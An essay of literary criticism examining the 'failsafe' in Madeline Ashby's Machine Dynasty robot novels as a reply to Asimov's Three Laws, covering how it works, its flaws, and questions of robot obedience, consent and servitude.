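# The failsafe in Madeline Ashby's Machine Dynasty novels as a critique of Asimov's Three Laws

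## The Three Laws and the church that built Ashby's robots

The Machine Dynasty is a trilogy of science fiction novels by Madeline Ashby: *vN* (2012), *iD* (2013) and *ReV* (2020). Most of its main characters are humanoid robots who live and work among humans, and almost all of these robots have a built-in reaction that the books call the failsafe. A robot with a working failsafe cannot hurt a human, and it breaks down, sometimes permanently, if it watches one suffer.

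The failsafe closely resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which the robots in his stories of the 1940s obey. Reviewers of *vN* noticed the resemblance. Boing Boing (2012) described the failsafe and added, in brackets, "sound familiar?" *The Electric Things Have Their Life Too* (Raets, 2012) called it a variation on Asimov's laws, and *vN by Madeline Ashby* (Sawyer) called it "a kind of First Law". Ashby told PSTD, a magazine that published one of her short stories, that she had thought a lot about Asimov's work and about "the total absurdity of the Three Laws". It is therefore fair to read the failsafe as a critical reply to Asimov. Ashby can work out what might follow from a premise, but her robots are fictional and give no evidence about how real machines behave.

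### Asimov's laws at work

Asimov first set out the laws in full in his short story *Runaround* (1942). In order of priority, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the First or Second Law.

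The second half of the First Law, about doing nothing, is the inaction clause.

The laws are written as a strict ranking, but inside the robot's brain, as Asimov imagines it, they act more like forces of varying strength, and the plot of "Runaround" depends on the difference. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, have just landed on Mercury to see whether a mining station there can reopen. They need selenium to repair the failing photo-cell banks that protect them from the sun, and only their robot, Speedy, can stand the heat long enough to fetch it. Donovan sends him to a selenium pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's plot of his radio signal shows that he has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men get near enough to call him, he answers with snatches of Gilbert and Sullivan.

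Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. Donovan's order pushes him towards it, and the Third Law pushes him away from danger. Normally the order would win easily. But Speedy is a new model, "as expensive as a battleship", so the manufacturer has given him an unusually strong Third Law, and Donovan gave the order casually, with no hint that two lives depended on it. The danger is carbon monoxide, which seeps out of the ground near the pool and at that temperature eats away the iron that Speedy is mostly made of. The ​danger grows as he gets closer, until at a certain distance the two pushes balance. If he strays outward the order drives him back in, and if he strays inward the Third Law drives him out, so he circles the pool at that distance, with half his brain in disarray from the conflict.

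The engineers first try to break the deadlock by increasing the danger to Speedy. They throw jars of oxalic acid behind him, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away, then returns as the gas disperses. Adjusting the pull of the Second or Third Law only changes where he circles. So Powell walks out into the sunlight, too far to get back alive, and calls for help. Because nothing can outweigh the First Law, Speedy comes to his senses and carries Powell into the shade. When Donovan then sends him to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, he returns with it in forty-two minutes.

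The laws misfire in "Runaround", the story that introduces them. Kara.Reviews' *Review of vN* points out that Asimov devised his laws to avert a robot apocalypse and then showed how they could go "horribly wrong". A critic of Asimov who overlooks this is attacking a position he did not hold. But the trouble on Mercury arises because a cautious manufacturer and a careless speaker have set two reasonable rules to the wrong strengths. The First Law, including its inaction clause, works perfectly and saves everyone. Ashby's failsafe is a version of that law, the one part of the machine that "Runaround" presents as completely reliable.

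### Ashby and her robots

Ashby is a novelist and professional futurist in Toronto. According to Locus's 2020 profile *Madeline Ashby*, she grew up outside Seattle, moved to Canada in her early twenties, and earned a master's degree on Japanese animation, cyborg theory and fan cultures, then a second in strategic foresight. She has written science fiction prototypes, which are short stories that try out a possible technology, for clients including Intel Labs and the Institute for the Future.

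Ashby's robots are called vN, after the mathematician John von Neumann. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ashby, Madeline* traces the idea to his theory of a "universal constructor". The vN have graphene bones and silicone skin, and they eat special food. One that eats enough produces a copy of itself, called an iteration. A clade is a line of vN that share a model, and therefore a face, and each clade was designed for a particular job. In *vN*, five-year-old Amy Peterson lives with a human father, Jack, and a vN mother, Charlotte, who keep her hungry so that she will grow no faster than a human child. Her grandmother Portia turns up at her kindergarten graduation, kills a boy and fights Charlotte. Amy eats Portia alive, but Portia survives as a second mind in Amy's memory. Because Amy has looked at the dead boy without breaking down, everyone present knows that her failsafe does not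 work, and she goes on the run. She meets Javier, a vN from a forestry clade, who becomes her partner and the hero of *iD*. Salon Futura's *Rev* recounts that by *ReV*, Portia has spread through the internet and wants to kill all the humans, while Amy has learned to disable other robots' failsafes and is looking for a peaceful way out. In *My Favorite Bit*, Ashby calls these "robot novels that don't centre humans".

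### Company for the damned

Some Protestants expect the Rapture, when Jesus will take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else on Earth to face a time of war and suffering called the Tribulation. In Ashby's novels, a global megachurch called New Eden Ministries expects it at any moment. About twenty years before the prologue of *iD*, its pastor and chief executive, Jonah LeMarque, asked a group of young ministers what they would do if they really took the Rapture seriously. They raised money to build robot companions for the people who would be left behind. According to the prologue of *vN*, reprinted in StoryBundle's *The Complete Machine Dynasty*, the donations went to programmable matter, natural language processing, and affect detection, which is software that infers a person's emotion from their face, voice or body. The companions must never hurt a human, because that would be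 the role of the Horsemen of the Apocalypse.

Sawyer complained that *vN* never makes clear why a church would want to do this. *iD*, published the following year, offers a reason of sorts. In its prologue, reprinted in StoryBundle's *iD*, LeMarque cites the saying of Jesus that whatever we do to the least of our fellow men we do to him, and presents the robots as an act of charity towards people who will have no one else. He then undercuts this by joking that God gave Adam Eve, but the church can do a little better, because the robot in the room at least "knows how to follow an order". New Eden calls its robots "helpmeets". Sawyer notes that the word need not be sexual in the Bible but is certain that New Eden means it sexually.

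LeMarque is speaking at a meeting of the church's archbishops in Redmond, Washington, where an engineer named Derek first raises the possibility that the failsafe will not work. A headhunter for the church recruited Derek after an earthquake destroyed his university laboratory, telling him that the church already had plenty of true believers. Derek has stayed up all night writing a report on why the project will fail, and his main worry is affect detection. A robot that must protect humans has to be able to identify them, and New Eden wants it to do so by reading their emotions.

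Derek tells the archbishops that this is hard to engineer and "notoriously subjective". You can learn almost nothing from software that analyses only a face, without measurements from the body. People are not much better at reading faces. When Derek once had the archbishops plot stock photographs of faces on a chart of emotions, they spent the afternoon arguing over "angry or constipated". He wrote his thesis on a girl who died on a ferry crossing the Bosphorus. She had just been through a breakup, and when the system classified her expression as pensive, the ferryman shot her. In response, one archbishop asks whether Derek's own difficulty with reading people has biased him.

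New Eden's problem is whether robots can recognize a human, whereas robot stories are usually about whether humans can recognize a robot. In his notes to a podcast interview about *ReV*, Wolf quotes Ashby on how few stories there are about "robots who are the ones judging what a human being actually is".

The most important reply comes from Archbishop Yoon, who is attending from Seoul through a remote-controlled android and may have been drinking. He says that humans are imperfect copies of God and robots are copies of the copies, so people shouldn't expect too much of them. Besides, "they're only being developed for the Rapture, anyway", and they aren't consumer technology. Derek has heard this before. He points out that the church is building machines to help people without caring whether they do, and asks, "What if the failsafe fails?" The archbishops look annoyed. They have children and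 grandchildren by now, and after twenty years they have lost interest just when somebody needs to make sure that the failsafe works. LeMarque, who has been half listening from home, says that if Derek thinks it isn't good enough, it isn't, and then disappears from the screen. The archbishops agree to read the report, schedule another meeting and pray. Meanwhile Susie, the prototype at Derek's side, has been writing the same four words on her tablet over and over.

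Yoon's argument is more reasonable than it sounds, but it holds only if the world really is about to end. In that case, a companion that sometimes malfunctioned might well be better than none, and nobody would have time to test it properly. People do accept risks from emergency equipment that they would never accept from household appliances.

### The product outlives the plan

Raets notes that when *vN* opens, the Rapture has not happened and the vN are slowly becoming part of ordinary society. According to the publisher's description of *ReV*, it "finally comes to pass" in the third book. Members of New Eden's youth group bring a class action against LeMarque and many of his council over the use of their bodies as models in a pornographic game. To pay for the settlement, the church sells licences to its vN patents and the rights to the programming interfaces, all of which have gained value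 during LeMarque's years of appeals. LeMarque refuses to give up the failsafe, claiming that if it stays proprietary, no one can ever use the vN to hurt people. The judge who sentences him is the first to remark on the irony.

So other people can now make and sell the robots, but the failsafe that is supposed to keep everybody safe still belongs to the church of a man in prison. The public seems to have only a vague idea of what it has bought. In a chapter of *vN* reprinted by StoryBundle, a guard tells Amy after her arrest that "a bunch of Bible-thumpers" designed her. She knows, and says they wanted the vN "to take care of everybody God didn't like". The guard cannot tell her whether the designers left "some piety programming" inside. LeMarque continues to profit from what only he knows. By *ReV*, according to Salon Futura, governments desperately want a secret plan that he supposedly drew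 up for disposing of the vN, and he is well aware of how strong his position is.

Meanwhile the robots have moved into kitchens and classrooms. Shops sell vN versions of popular foods, and vN work at snack counters for the minimum wage. Amy's school keeps her out of games because seeing a classmate fall off the monkey bars and crack his head might set off her failsafe. The same reaction would probably have hindered the vN in their original purpose. Boing Boing calls them "a kind of relief mission" for those left behind, and adds that being in the same room as a human with a cut can send one into catatonia. The Tribulation would presumably injure many people. A nursing clade has special programming that lets it give injections and set bones, but the other vN would collapse at the first casualty. New Eden gave much more thought to preventing the vN from harming people than to whether they would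 be able to help.

U.S. Robots and Mechanical Men, the manufacturer in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), depends on winning customers and placating enemies. Labour unions oppose it, religious groups call its staff blasphemers, and New York bans robots from the streets at night. George Weston, who spent half a year's income on a robot nursemaid for his daughter, discussed the First Law at length when he bought it. A company engineer overhauls the robot twice a year, and the company will buy it back if the family tires of it. A March 2026 Deseret News article on the Three Laws explains the First Law similarly, saying Asimov thought that humans would never welcome robots in large numbers unless something blunted their fear. In Ashby's version, religious people build the robots, and they do not expect to be around to deal with customers' complaints.

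U.S. Robots makes its robots safe partly to help sell them. In *Runaround*, Powell recalls that the makers of the first talking robots were fighting off a ban, so they gave the robots "good, healthy slave complexes" and would not let them walk about without a human rider. The company's wish to protect an expensive product also left Speedy circling the pool. Still, the company has to live with its mistakes, and it sends people out to find them. New Eden's members planned to be in heaven, and they thought of the robots' users as sinners who could make do with whatever they were given.

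All this explains why the failsafe is badly made, but it does less to explain what is wrong with the idea of a failsafe. If the archbishops had listened to Derek, or if U.S. Robots had taken over the project and tested it for another twenty years, the vN might have recognised human pain without error. Even then, the children in Amy's class could still have brought her down by falling off the monkey bars.

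## How the failsafe works and how it differs from the Three Laws

The monkey bars are a danger to Amy because the failsafe responds to what a vN sees and hears. Neither prologue lists the failsafe's rules the way Asimov listed his laws, but the vN behave consistently enough for a reader to reconstruct them. When a vN notices someone and believes that person is human and in pain, it feels driven either to help or to stop looking. If it can do neither, it breaks down, which the novels call failsafing.

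Critics disagree about what the vN do just before they break down. Wolf writes that they must aid humans in distress or self-destruct. In *vN: Asimov's Laws lead to Pedophilia* (2018), Robin Murphy, a roboticist who writes about robots in science fiction, describes the failsafe as a physical compulsion to help, followed by illness if the vN can't. But a 2016 post on the personal blog Smorgasbook describes the vN as looking away and not intervening. In the novel *vN*, they both help and look away, sometimes on the same page.

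### From noticing to breaking down

In the prologue of *vN*, which StoryBundle reprints, Charlotte has been searching online for vN of her clade and marking them on a map. They cluster in the American southwest, where the Border Patrol sometimes finds them guiding migrants across the desert. Amy explains to her father that the failsafe made them help even though it was illegal. This is the most attractive effect of the failsafe that anyone in the prologue reports. But Charlotte's clade is the nursing clade, and according to Murphy, its designers deliberately weakened its failsafe so that nurses could tolerate causing some pain. The vN who help these strangers therefore have a weaker failsafe than most. Ashby doesn't comment on this, and there may be a simpler explanation for their help. A lost and thirsty person needs water and a guide, and a vN can provide both without looking at a wound.

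Elsewhere people mostly try to keep suffering out of the robots' sight. When Charlotte watches television, an eye-shaped gear symbol warns of any programme that might set off her failsafe, and the system delays the signal while it looks for a suitable alternative. In a later chapter, which Ashby (2012) published as *vN (Excerpt)*, Amy finds work at the Electric Sheep, a restaurant chain for humans and vN, where every screen shows a "vN-friendly" channel. Murphy notes that an action film can give a vN seizures, because it sees an actor being shot and cannot step in. The failsafe reacts to signs of suffering even when, as in a film, nobody is actually suffering. Smorgasbook suspects that imagining an injury too vividly would also trigger it.

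Jack has warned Amy off violent computer games for the same reason, and she ignores him. On the day of her graduation he finds her fighting a shipload of zombies and asks how she can tell that her treacherous first mate is only part of the game. She tells him she knows "the difference between adapted and automatic". Amy's failsafe doesn't work, so her calm isn't evidence that other vN can tell a character from a person, though it may seem so on a first reading. If other vN could, all the screening would be unnecessary. Ashby may have included the games as an early clue that Amy's failsafe is broken.

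When Jack covers her eyes at the graduation, he is afraid of what a breakdown would do to her and is thinking of sudden memory corruption. The prologue of *iD*, also on StoryBundle, describes failsafing more fully. Susie, the prototype who lives with Derek, stabs him with a screwdriver because she has decided he is another robot. At first she only stares at the wound and holds him in her lap. She wipes away his tears, licks her fingers, and sees his blood on her other hand. Then she stutters, and her finger jerks in the air like a video that keeps buffering. She gets stuck on the words "real boy", repeats them faster until they run together, and falls to the floor. The older prototypes she has been keeping in the attic take up the same words and slowly raise their fingers towards their own eyes.

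Susie breaks down too late to protect Derek, because the failsafe depends on what she believes she is seeing, and she believed she was stabbing a machine.

Smorgasbook compares the reaction to a fatal allergy, and Amy describes it in similar terms. Shari, who manages the Electric Sheep, thinks the failsafe makes vN love people. Amy carefully distinguishes it from love, saying "it just makes us sick". Shari calls this "a humane response to inhuman behaviour". Amy has never been sick in this way, but her description fits what happens to Susie. The reaction is also an odd thing to build into the vN, because they feel no physical pain of their own. At the end of her shifts, Amy amuses the cooks by dipping her hand in beer batter and then in the deep fryer, and pulling off the crisp batter like a glove. A normal vN could presumably do the same, yet would collapse if a cook burned his thumb.

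### The boy at the lake

On the morning of the graduation, Jack takes his wife, Charlotte, to Lake Temescal. Near them, a high school student skinning a pineapple cuts deep into his fingers and swears. Jack turns round, sees blood, and immediately checks on Charlotte, who is staring at the sand between her toes. A homeless vN at a picnic table has hidden his head in his arms, and the vN at the snack counter have shut their eyes.

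Charlotte offers to help, since her clade has a healthcare plug-in, but Jack points out that hers is deactivated. He says he won't have his wife "shorting out because some kid can't use a knife", and goes over himself. By then the boy has put his hand in a cooler of ice, and his friends are looking for skin glue. Jack thinks the cut is probably deep enough to ask a doctor about, but that glue will do for now. He tells the boy he's fine and explains how to cut a pineapple safely.

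So only humans help the boy. Several vN are within earshot, each much stronger than a person, and one belongs to a line of nurses, but the failsafe has made them useless to him. New Eden had paid for the vN so that people in trouble would have company. The boy notices the problem and tells Jack he wishes the vN could help with this kind of thing. Jack replies that they help with all kinds of things. When the boy asks what happens when Jack cuts himself shaving, Jack falsely answers that he doesn't cut himself any more. He has lived with a vN for years and hides his shaving cuts from her.

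The vN at the lake shut their eyes because that is the quickest way to stop the failsafe reaction, not because they are callous. The sight or sound of an injury triggers the reaction, so a vN can end it by treating the injury or by no longer perceiving it, and shutting its eyes is faster and safer than dressing a wound. The migrants in the desert were lucky that a vN could bear to look at their trouble. If the boy had been alone and bleeding badly, the vN around him would have had even more reason to keep their eyes shut.

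Amy's school works on the same principle. Jack suggests that the staff watch the human children more closely, so that Amy can join in. Her principal, Mrs Lindsay, agrees that a playground accident wouldn't be Amy's fault, but adds that it is "definitely her problem". Amy spends break times talking to the teachers. Jack and Mrs Lindsay both treat the failsafe as a kind of medical condition, managed by keeping vN away from anywhere a human might get hurt.

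### Reading pain from a face

The failsafe depends on a vN recognising pain, and Derek doubts that it can. The chart he gave the archbishops plotted arousal (how worked up a person is) against valence (how pleasant the feeling is). Agony and ecstasy are both high in arousal, and both can produce screwed-up eyes and an open mouth, so a machine that gets the valence wrong will mistake one for the other.

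Derek compares the decision to an XOR function, a logical operation that returns a yes when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The failsafe has to classify a reaction as either pain or pleasure, laughter or crying, and can't answer "a bit of both". Derek has told the archbishops that even a sophisticated network can make such a decision only if engineers first reduce its model of emotion to roughly the level of emoticons. He also begins the meeting by telling them that most human interaction is a performance, and that people often overdo it, like a car salesman who is always cheerful. Software that reads faces can detect only the performance, which would explain why a vN can fall ill from watching an actor.

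Psychologists have made a similar point about real faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the research, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that people's faces vary a good deal when they feel the same emotion, and that the same expression can go with different emotions. The review covered anger, fear and four other emotions but not pain, so it supports Derek's caution more than his complaint that the machines have "no idea".

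The novels suggest that he overstates his case a little. At the lake, the vN hear a shout as well as see a face, and Susie breaks down only after she has tasted Derek's tears and seen his blood on her hand. The failsafe seems to work better with evidence like this than with a face, and it would work much less well when someone suffers quietly.

### Clause by clause

Smorgasbook and Murphy both compare the failsafe with Asimov's laws one law at a time. The table lists the two halves of the First Law separately because the failsafe treats them very differently.

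| | Three Laws | Failsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | A robot may not injure a human. | A vN that knowingly hurts a human breaks down. |
| Inaction | A robot may not stand by while a human comes to harm. | A vN must help or stop watching. |
| Obedience | A robot must obey, unless a human would come to harm. | No separate rule, but a strong urge to please humans. |
| Self-preservation | A robot must protect itself, if the other laws allow it. | Disputed: Smorgasbook finds no such rule, while Murphy thinks it survives. |

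The greatest change is to the inaction clause. Once a robot in an Asimov story has noticed a danger, it can't escape its duty to act by looking away, but it is excused if it is powerless to help. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an analysis for computing professionals, cites a case in which a robot that knows it cannot save someone is free of the First Law, and so doesn't destroy itself in a pointless attempt. Ashby reverses both conditions, so that a vN can escape the failsafe by looking away, but is destroyed if it has to watch harm it is powerless to stop. Smorgasbook remarks that vN can't even die to protect a human, because they would be dead long before they could do anything useful.

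Smorgasbook notes that the vN are fairly relaxed about disobeying people, except when it comes to sex. Strange Horizons, reviewing *vN*, complained that Ashby never explains how a horror of human suffering turns into a tendency to obey. Murphy suggests that the two are linked because refusing people upsets them.

Murphy and Smorgasbook disagree about self-preservation partly because they are looking for different things. Murphy is right that the vN have the instinct. Homeless vN eat electronic waste to survive, and everyone who shuts their eyes at the lake is protecting themselves. But Asimov ranked self-preservation among his laws, so when one of his robots sacrifices itself, somebody should benefit, and nobody does when the prototypes in the attic reach for their eyes.

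Roughly, Asimov's robots follow rules while the vN have a bodily reaction. But Asimov's laws are also built into his robots' brains, and his robots broke down before Ashby's did. Clarke quotes a later novel in which a robot caught between two equally strong and contradictory orders goes into "mental freeze-out". More sophisticated robots avoid this by choosing one order at random and sticking to it.

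Asimov's First Law lets a robot compare a small harm with a large one, which the failsafe does not obviously allow. In Asimov's first robot story, the nursemaid Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. Clarke points out that Robbie must have judged it better for her to be winded than run over. A vN in his place would have to hurt a child and hear her gasp. It might manage that in time, but nothing in the failsafe reaction takes account of the tractor she has escaped, which is why the nurses needed a special version. A vN can also break down without facing a dilemma. Speedy circled his pool because an order and a danger pulled him in opposite directions, but the vN at the lake had no conflicting orders and broke down because of a boy with a pineapple.

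### Ashby's quarrel with Asimov

When Ashby spoke to PSTD of "the total absurdity of the Three Laws", she could have meant that they would never work in a real machine. Many people assume they would. The roboticist Bartneck (2021), in *The Laws Of Robotics*, reports that when he discusses machine ethics with journalists or policymakers, they often reply that Asimov has already solved the problem. Murphy has encountered the same belief and wrote a paper with the cognitive scientist David Woods on why the laws are unworkable and what might replace them.

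This would be a rather weak criticism of Asimov, though, because he depended on the laws' weaknesses. Clarke quotes him as saying that the laws contained "just enough ambiguity" to keep him supplied with plots.

Ashby's complaint is mainly about Asimov's stories as fiction, and she doesn't go on to discuss engineering. She tells PSTD that the stories are "basically programming story problems", that they are riddles, and that she never connected with them "emotionally or aesthetically". In *My Favorite Bit*, she promises that her own novels are not "dry, lifeless Asimovian logic problems". She told Locus that she preferred the Frank Herbert end of her father's shelves to the Asimov end. She admires Philip K. Dick because his characters feel like actual people, who are petty and get scared, and she values horror for its focus on emotion.

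"Runaround" mostly supports her criticism. The reader follows the two engineers as they work out what is wrong with Speedy, and when he sings Gilbert and Sullivan, they treat it as a symptom. Even when Powell risks his life at the climax, he is solving the puzzle. Asimov chose to write this way because he was tired of robots that turned on their makers and wanted his to be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". But "lifeless" is unfair to "Robbie", which is about how much a child loves her robot.

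Ashby has also been more generous about Asimov. In Civilian Reader's *Interview with Madeline Ashby* (2012), shortly before *vN* came out, she listed his robot tales among the novel's obvious inspirations, along with Ray Bradbury, Stephen King and *Blade Runner*. She also jokes at his expense in the novel, where the truck that comes to take Amy away for research has "Isaac's Electronics" painted on its side.

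Ashby told PSTD that *vN* began as a story about a man who discovers that his wife and daughter are machines, until she realised that the machines were more interesting. The scene at the lake would have made a good Asimov puzzle, in which several robots that cannot bear human suffering sit near a bleeding boy and none of them moves. Asimov might have had Powell and Donovan investigate. Ashby tells the reader why almost at once, and spends the rest of the scene on Charlotte's offer to help, Jack's refusal, and his lie about shaving.

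## How protection becomes obedience, and why consent fails

The failsafe has no equivalent of Asimov's Second Law, yet people in Ashby's novels can get a great deal of what they want from a vN, sex included. Murphy thinks that the rule against harm is enough to explain this. On Murphy's reading, the failsafe covers psychological harm as well as injury, so the vN feel compelled to keep people happy. With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs:

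1. A vN cannot bear human distress, and hurt feelings are a kind of distress.
2. Refusing people what they want often hurts their feelings.
3. So a vN finds refusal painful, and sometimes impossible.
4. If a vN would have said yes whatever it wanted, its yes does not show that it consents.
5. So anyone who wants to exploit a vN need only ask, and perhaps look upset.

Murphy allows that a sentient vN no longer strictly has to obey, and that the "must" of the Second Law weakens to "has a strong preference for". But Murphy asks what difference this makes when the preference is hard-coded, and points out that any human can give the order. If the argument is right, some people will also get more obedience than others. Donovan's order to Speedy was weak because he gave it casually. A request to a vN would be weak if the person asking didn't much mind a refusal, and strongest if they took refusal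 very badly.

Asimov had already counted hurt feelings as harm. In "Liar!" (1941), published the year before "Runaround", U.S. Robots accidentally makes a robot, Herbie, who can read minds. Herbie tells the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, that the colleague she secretly loves also loves her, and tells an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and named him as successor. Both claims are false. Calvin realises that Herbie tells people what they long to hear because he knows the truth would disappoint them, and he treats disappointment as an injury under the First Law. In revenge, she presses him with a question that will hurt someone whether or not he answers it, until his mind breaks down.

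Herbie can read minds because of a manufacturing mistake. Asimov's other early robots can't, so people's hurt feelings seldom trouble them. New Eden deliberately built affect detection, which is much cruder than mind-reading, into every vN.

### Can a vN refuse?

Marina Berlin, who reviewed *vN* for Strange Horizons, was right that the novel never makes this argument. Murphy's account is a reader's reconstruction, written six years after the book came out. It works only if a vN reacts to a disappointed face roughly as it reacts to a bleeding hand.

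The failsafe responds to more than the sight of blood. Mrs Lindsay, the principal who keeps Amy out of playground games, is a vN herself, as she reveals when she tells Charlotte that she reached her full size in a year. She squeezes her eyes shut just after mentioning a child who cracks his head open, apparently because the thought alone is enough to disturb her. In pre-release chapters of *iD*, Javier begins to stutter when he imagines people dying in a submarine that surfaces too quickly. He also won't grow drugs in his garden, because it would literally give him a headache.

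These cases all involve physical injury. The failsafe's effect on feelings is clearer in the fondness it gives the vN for people. *iD* describes it as guaranteeing Javier's affection for humans as well as his protection of them, and his enjoyment depends on the signs of enjoyment he detects in the other person. A vN who pleases someone shares the pleasure, and so has a reason to say yes even when refusing would do little harm.

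Mrs Lindsay is also the best evidence on the other side. She tells Jack that his daughter is hungry and has no friends in her class, and warns that she may have to report him to the authorities. He is terrified and argues, but she doesn't give way. Perhaps she can do this because her failsafe puts protecting the human children in her school above a father's feelings. Still, a vN can evidently refuse a human sometimes, which fits Smorgasbook's view that sex is the exception.

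New Eden may have programmed compliance directly where it wanted it. In the prologue of *iD*, reprinted by StoryBundle, Derek reflects that Susie's programming ensures that she will do everything people request, without hesitation. LeMarque presented her to him like a company car, and she took it for granted that they would sleep together. If later vN inherited some of this programming, that would explain why they find sex so much harder to refuse than anything else, and Murphy's derivation would be only part of the explanation. The vN are exploitable as long as they can't refuse what exploiters want, even if they aren't obedient in general.

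### Jack's fear

In the prologue of *vN*, which StoryBundle reprints, Jack believes his daughter Amy would go willingly with any abuser who came along, because her failsafe "guaranteed that". Other parents imagine a stranger dragging their child away kicking and screaming, but Jack is afraid that Amy wouldn't resist, so nobody watching would see anything wrong.

He knows that some men keep vN girls small to abuse them, and when Mrs Lindsay talks of reporting him, he fears that the police will take him for one of these men. Later in the novel, Amy, working as a waitress, serves a man with two small vN daughters, who remind her of her own childhood. As Berlin recounts, she realises that he is a convicted paedophile who acquired the girls to abuse them, knowing that abusing a vN would not count as a crime.

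Berlin thought the scene powerful but the world around it exaggerated, because paedophiles seem to be almost the only people who have found a use for the vN. In the prologue, however, synthetic workers have replaced millions of people, and Jack and Charlotte show Amy stories about vN who act, cook and teach. But Berlin is right about whom Amy meets, since most of the female vN she encounters in relationships with men are victims of rape or other abuse.

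Jack is less suspicious about his own marriage. When the boy at the lake asks whether Charlotte belongs to him, he says that she belongs "with me, not to me". He thinks that doubting the reality of a vN's emotions is the one sin her human partner should never commit, and when Charlotte asks whether he believes she loves him, he says yes. Yet as far as he knows, she has the same failsafe that would make Amy go off with an abuser. He comes close to noticing the problem in Mrs Lindsay's office, when he begins to wonder whether Charlotte ever agreed with him about raising Amy slowly or was just going along with it. *iD* later implies that Charlotte had inherited Portia's freedom from the failsafe. If so, she was one of the few vN whose consent was meaningful, though Jack had no way of knowing this.

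Amy's failsafe doesn't work either, so she could have refused the abuser Jack has nightmares about. In *vN*, she learns that strangers assume she can't. Ashby told PSTD that the first thing a girl loses as she grows up is the sense that her body is her own, because other people feel free to touch and judge it. She called Amy's discovery that people see her as a doll "a good metaphor for that". The metaphor suits Amy better than it would Javier, because human girls also have no failsafe to stop them from refusing, yet can find that nobody expects them to say no.

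### Javier

Javier's failsafe works, and Berlin's review describes its worst consequence. A human woman who had become his lover sold one of his children to a paedophile. His programming made him feel that whatever she did was right, so he couldn't prevent the sale or stop loving her.

The failsafe protects only humans. Because the boy was a vN, Javier's programming took no account of the harm to the child, but opposing the woman would have upset a human. A robot father in an Asimov story might have been just as helpless if she had ordered him to stand aside, but he could still have hated her for it.

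Ashby told PSTD that nobody chooses whom they love, but that people can choose what to do about it and Javier can't. She called his life a "loop of toxic relationships". According to Wolf, she also said that the failsafe "became a way to talk about free will and consent". Berlin, reviewing *vN*, asks whether a vN can consent to anything in a relationship with a human, and regrets that Ashby leaves the question unexplored. This is a reasonable criticism of the first novel, and Smorgasbook made a similar one. But Ashby tells *iD*, published the following year, from Javier's point of view, and he argues with Amy about whether he can consent almost as soon as he appears.

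Amy and Javier are living together on an artificial island, and Javier wants them to become lovers. Amy refuses "because you can't choose". She behaves enough like a human to set off his attraction to humans, so she thinks he only likes her because his failsafe works. He has no answer to this. People have paid him for sex knowing he couldn't say no, and Amy doesn't want to be one more of them. He then asks her to remove his failsafe and promises he would choose her again, "free and clear".

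Javier's request that Amy remove his failsafe is hard to interpret. If the failsafe explains why he wants her, it may also explain why he is so willing to let her rebuild his mind. But if she disregards everything he says for that reason, he can never get rid of it. Amy tells him the change isn't easy, and eventually admits that it would show her all his memories, including everyone he has slept with, which she isn't ready to see. Javier attributes her reluctance to jealousy.

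Soon afterwards, when attackers reach the island, Amy stops the fight with an electromagnetic pulse that also knocks out Javier and his sons. He is furious that she refuses to have sex with him for fear of taking advantage of his programming, yet will knock him out without asking. She answers that someone was about to shoot him. She may have been right to do it, but in both cases she has decided for him. Although she takes his lack of consent seriously, she still ends up with a great deal of power over him. This goes well beyond what Berlin found in *vN*, but it still doesn't explain how New Eden's rule about suffering came to have such effects.

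### Asimov's servants

Bureau 42's *Novel Review* reads Ashby as asking whether laws like Asimov's amount to slavery, and quotes Portia's opinion that "real freedom is the ability to say no". In "Runaround", Asimov himself gives the first talking robots "slave complexes" and has them call Powell "Master". Powell and Donovan find these robots old-fashioned but say nothing more about it, and ride them across Mercury.

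By "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), Asimov was treating the subject seriously. Andrew, a robot who has served the Martin family for decades, has won his freedom in court. On his way to a library he meets two young men, who order him to take off his clothes and stand on his head. Then they talk about taking him apart, and about the fun of making him do it himself. Although he is legally free, the Second Law obliges him to obey them, and the First Law prevents him from fighting back. He lies on the ground trembling until one of the Martins arrives and frightens the men off by telling Andrew to walk towards them. The family then campaigns for a law against orders that harm robots, and after years of effort gets a weak one.

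Asimov had already seen that anyone could exploit an obedient robot, and that legal freedom would not protect it. The vN are in much the same position, since Smorgasbook notes that they officially own themselves. Ashby adds a robot that might not object to being exploited. Andrew obeys the young men though he dreads what they are about to do, and a bystander who understood robots would know that he needed help. But Javier is fond of the people who use him, and compares loving humans to loving a puppy that looks you in the eye and wets the rug.

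### Servants who want to serve

If a robot really enjoys serving people, it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged it. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended designing such robots against the usual view that they would be slaves. He developed the case in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), where he imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic that can make a person, in flesh or metal, with almost any built-in desires. Using it to make an ordinary baby seems no worse than other kinds of assisted reproduction. Making one who will dislike tobacco or love mathematics doesn't seem wrong either. Petersen moves in small steps from these cases to a robot that loves doing laundry, and can find no point at which using the machine becomes wrong.

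One objection is that the laundry robot isn't free, because somebody else chose its desires. Petersen replies that nobody chooses to enjoy food, and that Labradors want to fetch even though breeders gave them the desire. Another objection is that the robot's life would be poor compared with, say, a sculptor's. But this particular robot could never have been a sculptor, and the alternative was not existing. Petersen doubts that it is wrong to add a worthwhile life to the world merely because better ones are possible.

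Petersen's defence of robot servitude doesn't cover the vN. He says that if a robot reasoned its way out of wanting to serve, forcing it to continue would be wrong, and he rules out designing people for predictable misery. Javier wants his failsafe gone and can't remove it. He is gentle with human lovers partly because hurting them would corrupt his memory, and he calls this gentleness "self-preservation". New Eden built servants who enjoy pleasing people, but it also gave them a terrible penalty for failing to protect humans. Petersen could condemn that penalty and still defend building robots that enjoy doing laundry.

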